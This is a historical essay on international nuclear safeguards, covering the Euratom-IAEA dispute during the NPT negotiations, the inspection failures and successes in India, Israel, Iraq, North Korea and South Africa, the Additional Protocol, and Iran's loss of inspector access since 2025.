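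Euratom's founding treaty, signed in Rome in 1957, gave the Community formal ownership of its members' fissile material. Article 2 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* still lists this right. Companies kept and used the material, so the rule made little difference to reactor operators, but it mattered in the NPT talks. According to a formerly secret American history of those talks, which the U.S. Department of State released in 2018, the Americans told the Soviet side in August 1967 that Euratom owned all the fissile material in peaceful use in its member countries. They added that national officials could not even inspect four of Euratom's plants without its consent, so the IAEA would need an agreement with Euratom as well as with the governments.

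The safeguards chapter, as printed in the European Union's consolidated text (2016), requires operators to describe their plants, keep records and get approval for their methods of reprocessing spent fuel. Inspectors can go to any place, see any data and question anyone who works with the material, as far as their task requires. The IAEA's Statute had provided for much the same powers, but Euratom could enforce its own. If someone refuses an inspection, the Commission, the Community's executive, can ask for an order from the president of the European court, who must decide within three days. In an emergency the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the court's approval afterwards. It can punish a company with a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under outside management, or the removal of its nuclear material. The IAEA had no power over companies.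 It could report a defiant government to the UN and withdraw its own help, but it could not get a court to order an inspection.

Euratom's inspectors, however, checked only that nobody diverted material from its "intended uses as declared by the users", not whether a country was making weapons. France could declare material for its bombs without breaking this rule, and the treaty exempted the material from inspection once it was being processed for defence. At a West German power station, where the operator had declared a peaceful use, Euratom's test and the NPT's would normally have the same result. But the NPT also required a check that a non-nuclear-weapon state did not simply declare a different use.

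### The quarrel over self-inspection

In the spring of 1967 Moscow was insisting that the treaty's safeguards article name only the IAEA, according to the State Department's *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary* (Hughes, 1967). Soviet negotiators called Euratom's safeguards "self-inspection". In November Gromyko told the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, that the Euratom countries were trying to escape "honest" verification and that he did not like verification "en famille". He said Euratom could keep its inspectors, but he expected the IAEA would be left checking only their paperwork. He pointed out that the United States had itself refused to rely on paper checks when the Soviet Union proposed cuts in military budgets.

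Thompson replied that the comparison was unfair because each government would have reported on its own budget, whereas Euratom's inspections involved several countries, which would want to be sure there were no loopholes. This was reasonable up to a point, since West Germany's neighbours had their own reasons to fear a German bomb. But the secret 1957 agreement between West Germany, France and Italy had shown that members might cooperate on a bomb, in which case outsiders could not rely on them to inspect one another.

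The Europeans also had serious arguments. Jean Rey, the Commission's president, told the Americans in February 1968 that Euratom's system was working well and that the Community could not approve a treaty that would end that system. A second full set of inspectors would also mean more interruptions for companies that already had to satisfy the first. The NPT posed a legal difficulty as well because, as a paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives explains, it affected nuclear supply, the free movement of material and safeguards, all of which the members had entrusted to Euratom.

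West Germany and Italy also worried about France, which did not intend to sign the NPT. If the treaty broke up Euratom, France would escape international inspection even of its civilian plants. An Italian official feared that companies would then prefer to invest in France. The concern about French inspection is perhaps the best of the European arguments, because the IAEA could not have replaced Euratom in France without French consent.

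But Gromyko had some grounds for his suspicion about paperwork. When the West German government set out its idea of "verification" in November 1967, William Foster's deputy read it as allowing no IAEA inspectors in the Euratom countries. He told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the United States could not defend this, because the West would then be blocking nuclear arms control by refusing inspection. The Dutch also feared that the Commission would adopt the West German preference for paper checks. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger later indicated that he had replaced the November document with a friendlier letter.

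### A clause that did not name Euratom

In October 1967 the five Euratom members without nuclear weapons agreed on five principles for the safeguards article:

- Safeguards should apply to nuclear material, not to plants.
- Euratom should make the agreement with the IAEA.
- The IAEA should verify Euratom's safeguards.
- Suppliers should keep their promises to Euratom until the agreement was ready.
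- No deadline in the treaty should weaken Euratom's position in the talks.

The last two were connected, because if talks with the IAEA ran past the deadline, the treaty's rule on exports might leave European reactors without fuel. The Belgians asked for a guarantee. The British answered that supplies could continue as long as the buyers were negotiating in good faith, but the Americans called failure a "largely theoretical possibility" and avoided making an unconditional promise.

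On 2 November the Americans proposed that countries accept "safeguards, as set forth in an agreement" with the IAEA. The Soviets wanted the treaty to say "IAEA safeguards". The West Germans feared that if the treaty prescribed the IAEA's system, Euratom could negotiate only over how to apply it. The American wording left more room for an agreement under which the IAEA would check Euratom's system. British officials thought the two sides were by then so close that adding a comma might help them agree.

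The treaty nearly lost its safeguards article over the dispute. In December Philip Farley, a senior State Department official, proposed replacing the article with a general appeal for safeguards. He argued that inspections of declared plants gave only "marginal additional assurance" and were not worth the damage to relations with West Germany and Italy. The American disarmament agency objected that countries needed to know whether their rivals were keeping the treaty. Egypt, for example, would keep suspecting Israel unless inspectors visited Israeli plants. Farley was right that the article would do little against secret plants, but without it the treaty would not have required inspections even of declared ones.

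Moscow accepted the American wording in January 1968. In return, the Americans stated publicly that any agreement must let the IAEA provide "assurance that no diversion is taking place". The article allowed countries to make agreements "individually or together with other States", a phrase the Soviets had offered because they refused to have Euratom named in the treaty. West Germany had complained that the phrase did not fit Euratom, a supranational body and not just a group of states, so the Americans also put on record that the IAEA could make an agreement with another international organisation. This wording let both sides accept the treaty, but it left the IAEA and Euratom to work out how much the IAEA would inspect.

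### The offers to open civilian plants

The five also complained that their companies would have inspectors while their competitors in the nuclear powers would not. Canada told its NATO allies in September 1967 that it could drop its objection to unequal treatment if the United States and Britain publicly accepted inspections of their peaceful plants. On 2 December President Johnson promised that, once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, called Johnson's offer "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls".

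The United States was openly making bombs at other sites, so inspecting its power stations could not show whether it was a bomb-maker. The offers were meant to share the inconvenience of inspection and the risk to commercial secrets. They did this only in part, because the two governments could withhold plants on security grounds and the IAEA had little reason to use its scarce inspectors on the rest.

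They also took a long time to carry out. According to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1977), Britain signed its agreement with Euratom and the IAEA on 6 September 1976. France, still outside the NPT, had announced in May 1975 that it was ready to negotiate one too. The American agreement came into force in December 1980, thirteen years after Johnson's promise. The Soviet Union, which had refused to make any offer in 1967, brought an agreement covering some of its civilian plants into force in 1985.

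### From spot checks to joint inspections

Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the NPT but announced that they would ratify it only after reaching a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. The History and Public Policy Program's *Note to the Executive Management of Foreign Affairs on Euratom Verification Agreement* (1971) contains the governments' instructions to their negotiators. According to Fischer's *Nuclear Safeguards*, the governments had apparently agreed to propose that Euratom apply the safeguards the NPT required, while the IAEA merely made "spot checks" on Euratom's work. The IAEA's team did not know this when the talks began.

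The idea had a precedent in the 1958 agreement under which the United States left inspections to Euratom. The Commission had argued in September 1967 that the Community could not accept more checking by the IAEA than the Americans did on the material they supplied. But the 1958 agreement was between allies, and the NPT was supposed to reassure Moscow as well. Spot checks alone would also have taken away the IAEA's right to make independent measurements, which the same five governments had accepted earlier in 1971.

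The talks opened in November 1971 and took seven rounds. The IAEA reported that the negotiators had a text by July 1972. Euratom's governments and the IAEA's Board approved it that autumn, and the parties signed it in Brussels on 5 April 1973. The IAEA published it as INFCIRC/193, *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany* (1973).

Seven states signed the agreement with Euratom and the IAEA, though Fischer writes of five. The other two, Denmark and Ireland, had joined the Community in January 1973, after the negotiators finished the text. Both had made their own safeguards agreements with the IAEA in early 1972, which INFCIRC/193 replaced, according to a later IAEA notice. The agreement left out only Britain and France, the two Community members with nuclear weapons (Reuters, 1973).

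Under INFCIRC/193, Euratom applies its own safeguards and the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings, partly through "independent measurements and observations". A protocol divides the work:

| Task | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Plant descriptions | Collects them from operators | Examines them jointly with Euratom and can verify them at the plant |
| Accounts | Collects operators' reports, keeps central accounts and reports changes every month | Keeps its own inventory and checks the reports |
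| Planning | Schedules inspections and lists in advance what its inspectors will check | Decides, within agreed arrangements, which inspections to attend |
| Inspections | Carries them out | Watches Euratom's inspectors where that is enough, and makes other agreed checks itself |
| Samples | Takes them from randomly selected batches | Normally gets its own from the same batches at the same time |
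| Results | Sends working papers from shared inspections and reports on the others | Draws its own conclusions |

Watching someone weigh a container is nearly as good as weighing it, if the observer can trust the scale and the choice of container. The protocol therefore required the IAEA and Euratom to agree on how to choose random samples and check measurement standards. Once the IAEA's inspectors arrived, they could add a check to the plan only if it was essential and urgent, nobody could have foreseen the need, and they could not otherwise do their job.

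The two organisations also agreed on a maximum amount of inspection at each plant, and Euratom's inspectors would always spend more days there than the IAEA's. These limits applied only while Euratom supplied its reports and did its share of the inspecting. If the IAEA thought Euratom had stopped doing so, a joint committee would meet and could propose new limits. The arrangement saved the IAEA a great deal of work but made it depend on Euratom to do most of the inspecting well.

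For some purposes the agreement treated the seven countries as one. They shared a single exemption for up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium, whereas separate agreements would have given each country its own. But the IAEA's special checks on material entering or leaving a country did not apply to shipments within the Community, including those to France and Britain.

### Four more years

The five countries ratified the NPT together on 2 May 1975, two years after signing the agreement. Some still had to change their laws before IAEA inspectors could enter their plants. Euratom also had to rewrite its own rules, and the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3227/76* (1976) came into force in January 1977. The agreement, INFCIRC/193, took effect on 21 February, almost seven years after the NPT did. Even counting the treaty's eighteen-month limit from the day the five ratified,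 the agreement was more than three months late.

The IAEA and Euratom then had to settle the details for each plant, such as the strategic points and the amount of inspection. They had hoped to do this within ninety days, but it took until March 1979, when the French member of the Board, speaking for the Community, welcomed "the happy outcome of the negotiations". Until then the IAEA could inspect the material that Euratom had reported, but without agreed arrangements for every plant.

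### Japan asks for the same terms

Japan competed with the Euratom countries and was determined not to accept stricter inspections than they did. In 1967 its diplomats complained that Japanese industry disliked the IAEA's existing rules. They argued that the treaty should require only checks on the flow of material. Like the five, Japan refused to ratify until it knew the terms of its safeguards agreement, and it wanted those terms to be almost identical to Euratom's.

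A similar arrangement for Japan was harder to justify, because Japan had no multinational inspectorate. If the IAEA relied on Japanese inspectors as it relied on Euratom's, a government would be inspecting its own industry. The negotiators agreed on a similar protocol, but it would operate only if Japan built a national system as technically effective and independent as Euratom's. Japan took the agreement as an assurance of equal treatment. The IAEA also agreed to set up a senior group to advise the Director General on safeguards, and he told the Board in May 1975 that he was appointing its members.

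The IAEA's negotiators maintained that they made these arrangements purely for technical and organisational reasons. *Nuclear Safeguards* calls this "a convenient fiction", because the IAEA needed the concessions to get West Germany and Japan into the treaty. Japan ratified on 8 June 1976, and its agreement came into force on 2 December 1977.

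## What did the delay cost, and what did the finished system miss?

India had already exploded a nuclear device by the time Japan's safeguards agreement came into force in December 1977. Its plutonium came from CIRUS, the research reactor that Homi Bhabha had wanted to keep free of inspectors.

### CIRUS and the Indian test

In April 1956, when the IAEA's Statute was still a draft, Canada agreed to supply India with the CIRUS reactor as development aid. The United States sold India the heavy water, which slows neutrons enough for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction. India promised both suppliers that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but neither secured the right to send inspectors.

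The reactor started up in 1960 and produced up to 40 megawatts of heat, enough to make roughly 8 to 12 kg of plutonium in a year of steady running. In the mid-1960s India opened its own plant nearby to extract the plutonium. The device India exploded in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 used about 6 kg.

India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise. The claim had some basis, because the Americans had spent years studying how to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and the NPT itself promised its members the benefits of peaceful explosions. But a device that can dig a harbour can also be used as a weapon. The United States in 1970 and Canada in 1971 had warned India that they would not accept an explosion as a peaceful use. India disagreed, and the promises of 1956 did not define the term. The NPT avoids this argument by forbidding all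 nuclear explosive devices, but India never joined.

The best evidence that earlier inspections would have mattered comes from India's other imported reactors. By 1963, when India agreed to buy power reactors from the United States and Canada, both suppliers insisted on inspections. India did not use plutonium from those reactors in its test. Inspections may have deterred India, but it also had no need to risk a dispute over those reactors because it could use plutonium from CIRUS.

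If CIRUS had been under safeguards too, India would have had to break an agreement openly or build a plutonium reactor on its own. It did later build one, Dhruva, which started up in 1985, but its engineers had learned a great deal from CIRUS. Inspections would probably have delayed an Indian bomb by some years, but they would not have changed India's reasons for wanting one. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its own bomb in 1964.

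### Dimona

Earlier inspections would probably have made less difference in Israel. In 1957 France secretly agreed to help it build a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and an underground plant to extract plutonium. American intelligence learned of the project only a few years later. It tended to underestimate the project's progress through the 1960s, as Miller (2017) recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*.

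Norway sold Israel 20 tonnes of heavy water in 1959. Unlike Canada, Norway obtained a right to inspect, but used it only once, in 1961. American scientists visited Dimona almost every year from 1961 to 1969. Their hosts controlled what they saw, and the scientists never found the underground plant. By the end of those visits, Israel probably had its first bombs.

Late inspections were only part of the problem at Dimona. Israel had foreign visitors from the start, but they lacked the right to search, and their governments did not press hard for it. France was then working on its own bomb and saw Israel as an ally against Egypt. The Statute let France export a reactor without telling the IAEA, and a stricter Statute would have bound France only if it had signed and kept its word.

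### Did civilian help make weapons programmes more likely?

India and Israel are only two cases, and dozens of other countries received nuclear help without seeking a bomb. Political scientists have therefore compared many countries to see whether those that received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann compiled data on more than 2,000 agreements for peaceful nuclear cooperation and found that countries with more of them were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to get them. He argues that civilian help provides training and equipment that make a bomb cheaper, and that this matters most when a government feels threatened. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig focused on "sensitive assistance", meaning bomb designs and the technology for enrichment or reprocessing. He found that it made countries more likely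 to acquire nuclear weapons, as one would expect from Dimona.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical aid, which earlier studies had left out even though it is more widely available than any other kind. In their data, countries that received aid on the nuclear fuel cycle (making, using and reprocessing fuel) were more likely to pursue weapons. This finding is awkward for the IAEA, which also has to guard against the misuse of its help.

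Cause and effect are hard to separate in all these studies. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign agreements and ask for training, so the wish for weapons might lead to the help rather than result from it. Agreements are also a poor measure of how much help a country received. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor.

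Miller therefore counted reactors instead. He looked at countries year by year from 1954 to 2000, so that India in 1960 is one observation and India in 1961 is another, and asked whether each country started a weapons programme the following year. The number of programmes in this table follows from his percentages:

| Power reactors in the country | Observations | Weapons programmes started | Chance per year |
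|---|---|---|---|
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | About 11 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | About 4 | 0.51% |

At these rates, a country with a power programme would have about a 14 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme within thirty years, against 6 per cent for a country without one. But the difference depends on only four weapons programmes. When Miller counted only operating reactors, one of those four remained, and the annual rate fell to 0.17 per cent, lower than for countries without an operating reactor.

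Rich industrial countries are also better able to build reactors and bombs. To allow for this and for political factors such as rivalries and alliances, Miller ran nine regressions, which estimate the effect of one factor while holding others constant. In seven of them, countries with power programmes had lower odds of pursuing weapons, but none of the nine results was statistically significant. When he used the broadest measure of a power programme and allowed for wealth and industry, having a programme raised the estimated odds by 40 per cent, while having a strong industrial base multiplied them by about seven. Power programmes did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Of the 9 countries that had a power programme while pursuing weapons, 4 succeeded, compared with 3 of the 8 that had no programme.

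Miller acknowledges that with so few weapons programmes in the data, his analysis could easily miss a real effect of moderate size. He also left out research reactors, so his results cannot show whether help like India received with CIRUS was dangerous. Fuhrmann may therefore be right about nuclear help in general even if Miller is right about power stations.

Miller's explanation for his results also suggests that controls may have helped. He argues that power programmes make weapons work easier technically but harder politically. They attract inspectors and spies, and they depend on foreign fuel that suppliers can cut off. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. If power programmes rarely led to bombs, that may be partly because governments feared they would and took precautions.

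Hymans (2011) argues that civil cooperation may "often subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's capacity to build weapons. This is a useful warning against assuming that every transfer of technology helps a weapons program, but it is hard to reconcile with India's experience with CIRUS.

On the whole, the studies suggest that nuclear help made it easier for some governments that wanted a bomb to build one, but there is much less evidence that it made governments want one. Pakistan decided to build a bomb in January 1972, soon after losing a war with India and eleven months before its first power reactor began operating. It later enriched uranium with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. IAEA inspectors count nuclear material, so they would not have noticed that he had taken the designs.

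The clearest harm from the delay was therefore the uninspected plutonium from CIRUS. The delay probably also made India and Israel less willing to accept comprehensive safeguards. When the NPT made these available, both countries already had plants that could make bomb material, and joining the treaty would have meant opening them to inspectors. They would have had much less to give up in 1957, though either might still have refused.

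### Iraq's second programme

The finished system failed to detect Iraq's secret programme, even though Iraq had ratified the NPT in October 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-supplied Iraqi research reactor that was subject to IAEA inspections. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret.

Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation. Strong magnets bend a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve than uranium-238, so the machine can collect the two separately. The Americans had used this method during the Second World War and then dropped it as inefficient, and Western intelligence was not looking for it. In 1983 the CIA found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq" and thought Iraq would need a foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. Miller judges that Iraq was probably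 only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War stopped it.

IAEA inspectors had been checking Iraq's declared reactor fuel about twice a year, and all of it was there. They uncovered the enrichment programme only after Iraq's defeat, when the Security Council gave them the right to go almost anywhere. Satellite pictures were crucial to that search, according to the IAEA Bulletin.

Iraq had also planned an ordinary diversion. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel and make a bomb. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, but by then Iraq might have finished extracting the uranium. Allied bombing interrupted the work. Roberts argues in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that nobody can rely on the safeguards system to react fast enough to such a diversion.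 The risk is greatest where a country keeps material that needs little further work before it can be used in a bomb, and more frequent inspections there would reduce that risk.

### North Korea's false declaration

Late inspection did cause harm in the case of North Korea, which joined the NPT in December 1985 but took more than six years, instead of the permitted eighteen months, to bring its safeguards agreement into force. In that time it ran a reactor at Yongbyon, unloaded some of the fuel and extracted plutonium without inspectors present.

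When the agreement came into force in April 1992, North Korea reported that it had obtained about 90 grams of plutonium in a single extraction in 1990. The inspectors could test this by estimating when the plutonium was last purified. Half of any amount of the isotope plutonium-241 decays into another element, americium, in about fourteen years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so a laboratory can estimate the date of the last purification by measuring how much has built up since. The samples from Yongbyon pointed to several extractions between 1989 and 1991.

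American satellites had meanwhile spotted two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the extractions. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of them. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to comply but imposed no sanctions.

Roberts counts North Korea as the only one of several cases in which the agency itself detected the violation. The detection was a technical success and came within months of the first inspections. But North Korea had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme in 1994 and collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty the following year and tested a bomb in 2006. Better inspectors in 1992 could not have prevented this, because other governments already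 knew North Korea had lied, but they could not agree on how to make it stop.

### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa mined its own uranium, enriched it at its own plant outside safeguards, and built six bombs. It dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991 and kept them secret until President F. W. de Klerk announced the programme in March 1993.

The agency had missed a clue in the meantime. South Africa had declared its enriched uranium when its safeguards agreement began, and an official later recalled that the amount enriched to 90 per cent "raised eyebrows" in the agency's Secretariat. Apparently nobody followed this up. Fischer reports the remark in the IAEA Bulletin and uses it to argue that the agency should worry less about offending its members.

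After the announcement, South Africa invited inspectors to go anywhere and see any record. They compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the uranium that remained, to check whether any was missing. They also examined what was left of the bomb programme and watched workers make the shafts at its test site unusable. In 1993 the agency reported that it had found no sign that South Africa's declaration was incomplete.

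The accounting worked well here, and it gave other governments evidence for a claim they would otherwise have had to take on trust. But the inspectors were checking a government that wanted them to succeed. South Africa had already decided to disarm, which *Nuclear Safeguards* attributes to the end of the Cold War and political change inside the country.

### The Additional Protocol

The cases of Iraq, North Korea and South Africa prompted the IAEA to revise its safeguards, and in May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540. Countries sign it in addition to their comprehensive safeguards agreements.

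Under the Additional Protocol, a government must also describe its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle, the workshops that make parts for enrichment machines, and every building on a nuclear site. It must report exports of specialised equipment, which the agency can ask the buyer's government to confirm. A government hiding a secret programme therefore has to tell many lies that are consistent with each other, rather than just leave out one thing.

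Inspectors can normally visit any of these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also send dust wiped from surfaces to a laboratory that can identify a femtogram of uranium or plutonium, a millionth of a billionth of a gram, and it is very hard to clean a building that well. If Iraq had accepted such a protocol in the 1980s, inspectors could have asked to see the buildings next to the ones they were visiting.

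But even under the Additional Protocol, inspectors need a reason to ask about a place far from any declared site, and they cannot roam a country looking for hidden plants. Fischer expected them to keep depending on national intelligence. He noted in the IAEA Bulletin that in 1977 a Russian satellite had found South Africa's preparations for a nuclear test. He wanted more countries to supply satellite pictures, so that none of them could easily mislead the agency.

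A country also has to agree to the Additional Protocol. More than 140 have brought one into force, but the NPT does not require it, and a government with something to hide has a reason to refuse. The wider search also takes more work, and the agency's budget has not kept up. Di Sario (2026), in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, reports that the agency has 2,500 staff and 180 member states, and that its flat budget has shrunk in real terms.

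### Iran since June 2025

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. It applied the Additional Protocol for a few years after 2003 and again from 2016, but stopped in February 2021. The IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

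Inspectors planned to visit the Isfahan plant on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026 in which the agency said it still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

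The agency has also lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Its last estimate was 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency's guidelines call for inspectors to check such material every month, but they have not seen it since the bombing began.

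In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the stockpile for a year and a half. Inspectors rely on an unbroken record of counts, seals and camera footage, so even if Iran let them back in, they would have to work out what had happened to the material since June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power station, which the strikes had not damaged.

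Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites again. The threat is credible, since Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that a second war, which began on 28 February 2026, also included strikes on nuclear facilities. Iran also told the agency that it feared leaks, because the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

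The four Western governments reply that no technical obstacle prevents inspections, and the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, says Iran is legally obliged to allow access. They have the better legal case, because the agreement remains in force and Iran says it intends to resume full inspections when conditions permit. But Iran's refusal is weak evidence about its intentions, because a government hiding its uranium to make bombs would keep inspectors away, and so might one that feared their findings would guide the next air strike.

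Earlier or stronger inspection rules would probably not have prevented this breakdown. INFCIRC/153 already gives inspectors the right to see the uranium, and before the war they were measuring it regularly. They lost access because of a war over what Iran might do with material the inspectors had found. The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it left outsiders knowing less about the uranium Iran had already enriched.

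The same dispute contributed to the failure of the conference that reviews the NPT about every five years. Diplomats from 130 countries met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 but could not agree on an eight-page document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The Americans insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded plants.

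It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the result "disastrous for this regime". That probably overstates the harm to inspections. Each country's safeguards agreement stays in force even when a conference fails, and inspections continued after the failures of 2015 and 2022. The quarrel over the attacks may do more lasting damage. Governments that join the NPT tell inspectors where their nuclear plants are, and they will be more reluctant to do so if they think this makes the plants easier to bomb.

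## What made the agency's powers grow?

Iran's safeguards agreement obliges it to show inspectors all its enriched uranium. No government had accepted such an obligation when the agency opened in 1957. How long the change took depends on when one starts and stops counting:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic test, July 1945 | Statute in force, July 1957 | 12 years |
| Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | Statute in force, July 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
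| Statute in force, July 1957 | First general rules, January 1961 | 3½ years |
| Statute in force, July 1957 | First inspection, 1962 | About 5 years |
| Statute in force, July 1957 | Comprehensive rules (INFCIRC/153), April 1971 | Nearly 14 years |
| Statute in force, July 1957 | Euratom agreement in force, February 1977 | 19½ years |

The twelve years from the bomb to the agency is the appropriate figure for arguing that governments respond slowly to a dangerous technology, but it includes several years when hardly anyone was negotiating. After Eisenhower dropped the demand for worldwide control, governments took less than four years to set up the agency.

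The nearly fourteen years between the Statute and INFCIRC/153 are the right measure of how long the weak agency took to become a strong one. Almost eleven of those years passed before the NPT opened for signature, and fewer than three afterwards. Governments therefore spent far longer deciding whether to accept such inspections than writing the rules for them.

The best measure of how well inspections protected anybody is the longest one, the time it took inspectors to gain access to the plants that matter, because rules achieve nothing until then. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* dates the end of the agency's exclusion from most of Western Europe to 1978, a year after the Euratom agreement took effect and a year before the two sides settled the last details. By then India had tested a bomb and Israel had probably had several for about a decade. India, Israel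 and Pakistan have never accepted comprehensive safeguards, so by this measure their delay continues.

### Agreement between Washington and Moscow

In his 1987 essay, Fischer credits the agency's recovery largely to détente and the convergence of American and Soviet views on safeguards in 1963. The timing of events over the next five years fits this explanation well. After the Soviet Union changed its vote, the Board extended its rules from small reactors to all reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel factories, and the two governments agreed on the NPT.

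Agreement between the superpowers only partly explains how the agency's powers grew. The Board approved its first rules in 1961 over Soviet opposition, because the West had a majority and nobody had a veto. After 1968 both superpowers wanted inspectors in West Germany and Japan, but they had to wait nine years while those countries bargained. Without Soviet support, the agency could probably have gone on inspecting what Western suppliers sold, but a treaty that obliged countries on both sides of the Cold War to open their whole nuclear programmes to inspection would have been very unlikely.

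A new Director General made cooperation easier but did not cause it. In 1961 the General Conference confirmed Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish scientist, by 46 votes to 16. Emelyanov, the Soviet delegate, walked out and said he would not speak to Eklund or answer his letters. Four years later the Soviet Union supported Eklund's reappointment. The Board had once met more than twice a week, but it came to need only two short sessions a year, besides brief meetings around the General Conference. Eklund ran the agency well, but he had been in office for only about a year and a half when the Soviet Union voted to extend inspections in June 1963.

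Fischer also mentions the surge in orders for nuclear power stations after Oyster Creek, an American plant he calls the first truly competitive one. The additional reactors increased both the inspectors' work and governments' worries. But the boom also gave West Germany and Japan large industries to protect, and so a reason to resist close inspection.

### The power of suppliers

Lawrence Scheinman, an American political scientist who later became an arms control official, wrote in a 1987 book that almost every significant step against the spread of nuclear weapons had originated in the United States, from the Baruch Plan to the promotion of the NPT (excerpted in Gruber's *Reading Material On Nonproliferation*). This is broadly right about the proposals, although Fischer notes that Ireland was the first country to propose a non-proliferation treaty. But it does not explain why the agency's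 powers grew when they did. Washington had promoted the agency throughout the 1950s while supplying customers directly and exempting Euratom. In the early 1960s it began to use its strength as a supplier on the agency's behalf.

The United States was in a strong position in the early 1970s because it still had a virtual monopoly on fuel for power reactors. Nearly all its customers objected when it transferred its inspections to the agency, so this part of the agency's growth probably would not have happened without American pressure.

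But a supplier can usually demand inspection only of what it sells, and a customer it badly wants to keep can refuse even that, as Euratom did. The United States also squandered much of its advantage as a supplier. According to Scheinman, in 1972 it replaced contracts based on a customer's requirements with ones that demanded fixed commitments and substantial payment in advance. Customers rushed to secure supplies, American enrichment plants could not meet the demand, and in July 1974 the government stopped signing new contracts. Other countries became surer that they needed their own enrichment plants.

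American leverage was therefore well past its peak when comprehensive safeguards took effect in West Germany and Japan in 1977. By then the NPT had partly replaced that leverage, because the treaty forbade all its members to export nuclear material without safeguards. The Belgians feared losing their fuel supplies, which suggests that this rule had some influence.

### Shocks

Fischer observes that countries with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when all was well and gave it more to do when things went badly. The record supports this only in part. The Soviet test of 1949 and the British test of 1952 led to no inspections. France first tested a bomb in February 1960, eleven months before the Board approved its first rules, but the agency's staff had drafted them in May 1959.

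China's test in October 1964 came too late to explain the Soviet change of vote. It is a much more plausible cause of the NPT, since the Americans and the Soviets each presented a draft treaty within a year. President Kennedy had already said there could be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the mid-1970s, and a test by a country as poor as China made that easier to believe. The superpowers might have negotiated a treaty even without China's test, because Moscow's main concern was West Germany.

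India's nuclear test in 1974 led to a quick but narrow change in safeguards agreements. Agreements with countries outside the NPT forbade using safeguarded material for "any military purpose", which left room for India's claim that its explosion was peaceful. In 1975 the agency's staff asked Spain, which was negotiating such an agreement, to rule out every kind of nuclear explosive. Spain did not want to be the first to change the wording, so the two sides kept the old text and exchanged letters stating that it covered all nuclear explosives. Later agreements said so directly. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 led to a much bigger change, the Additional Protocol, but that took six years. In both cases governments could amend the rules of an existing agency, which they had lacked in 1949.

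### Methods, staff and the Statute

At the Geneva talks of August 1955, scientists had little idea how to track nuclear material through a reactor. The Americans proposed using radioactive tracers, a plan they had drafted at short notice in a hotel room. Roehrlich (2018) calls it "half-baked" in *Negotiating Verification*. Methods improved mostly after governments had decided they wanted more inspection. The agency began its research programme in the mid-1960s, and between 1967 and 1969 its experts worked out how to account for a whole country's nuclear material.

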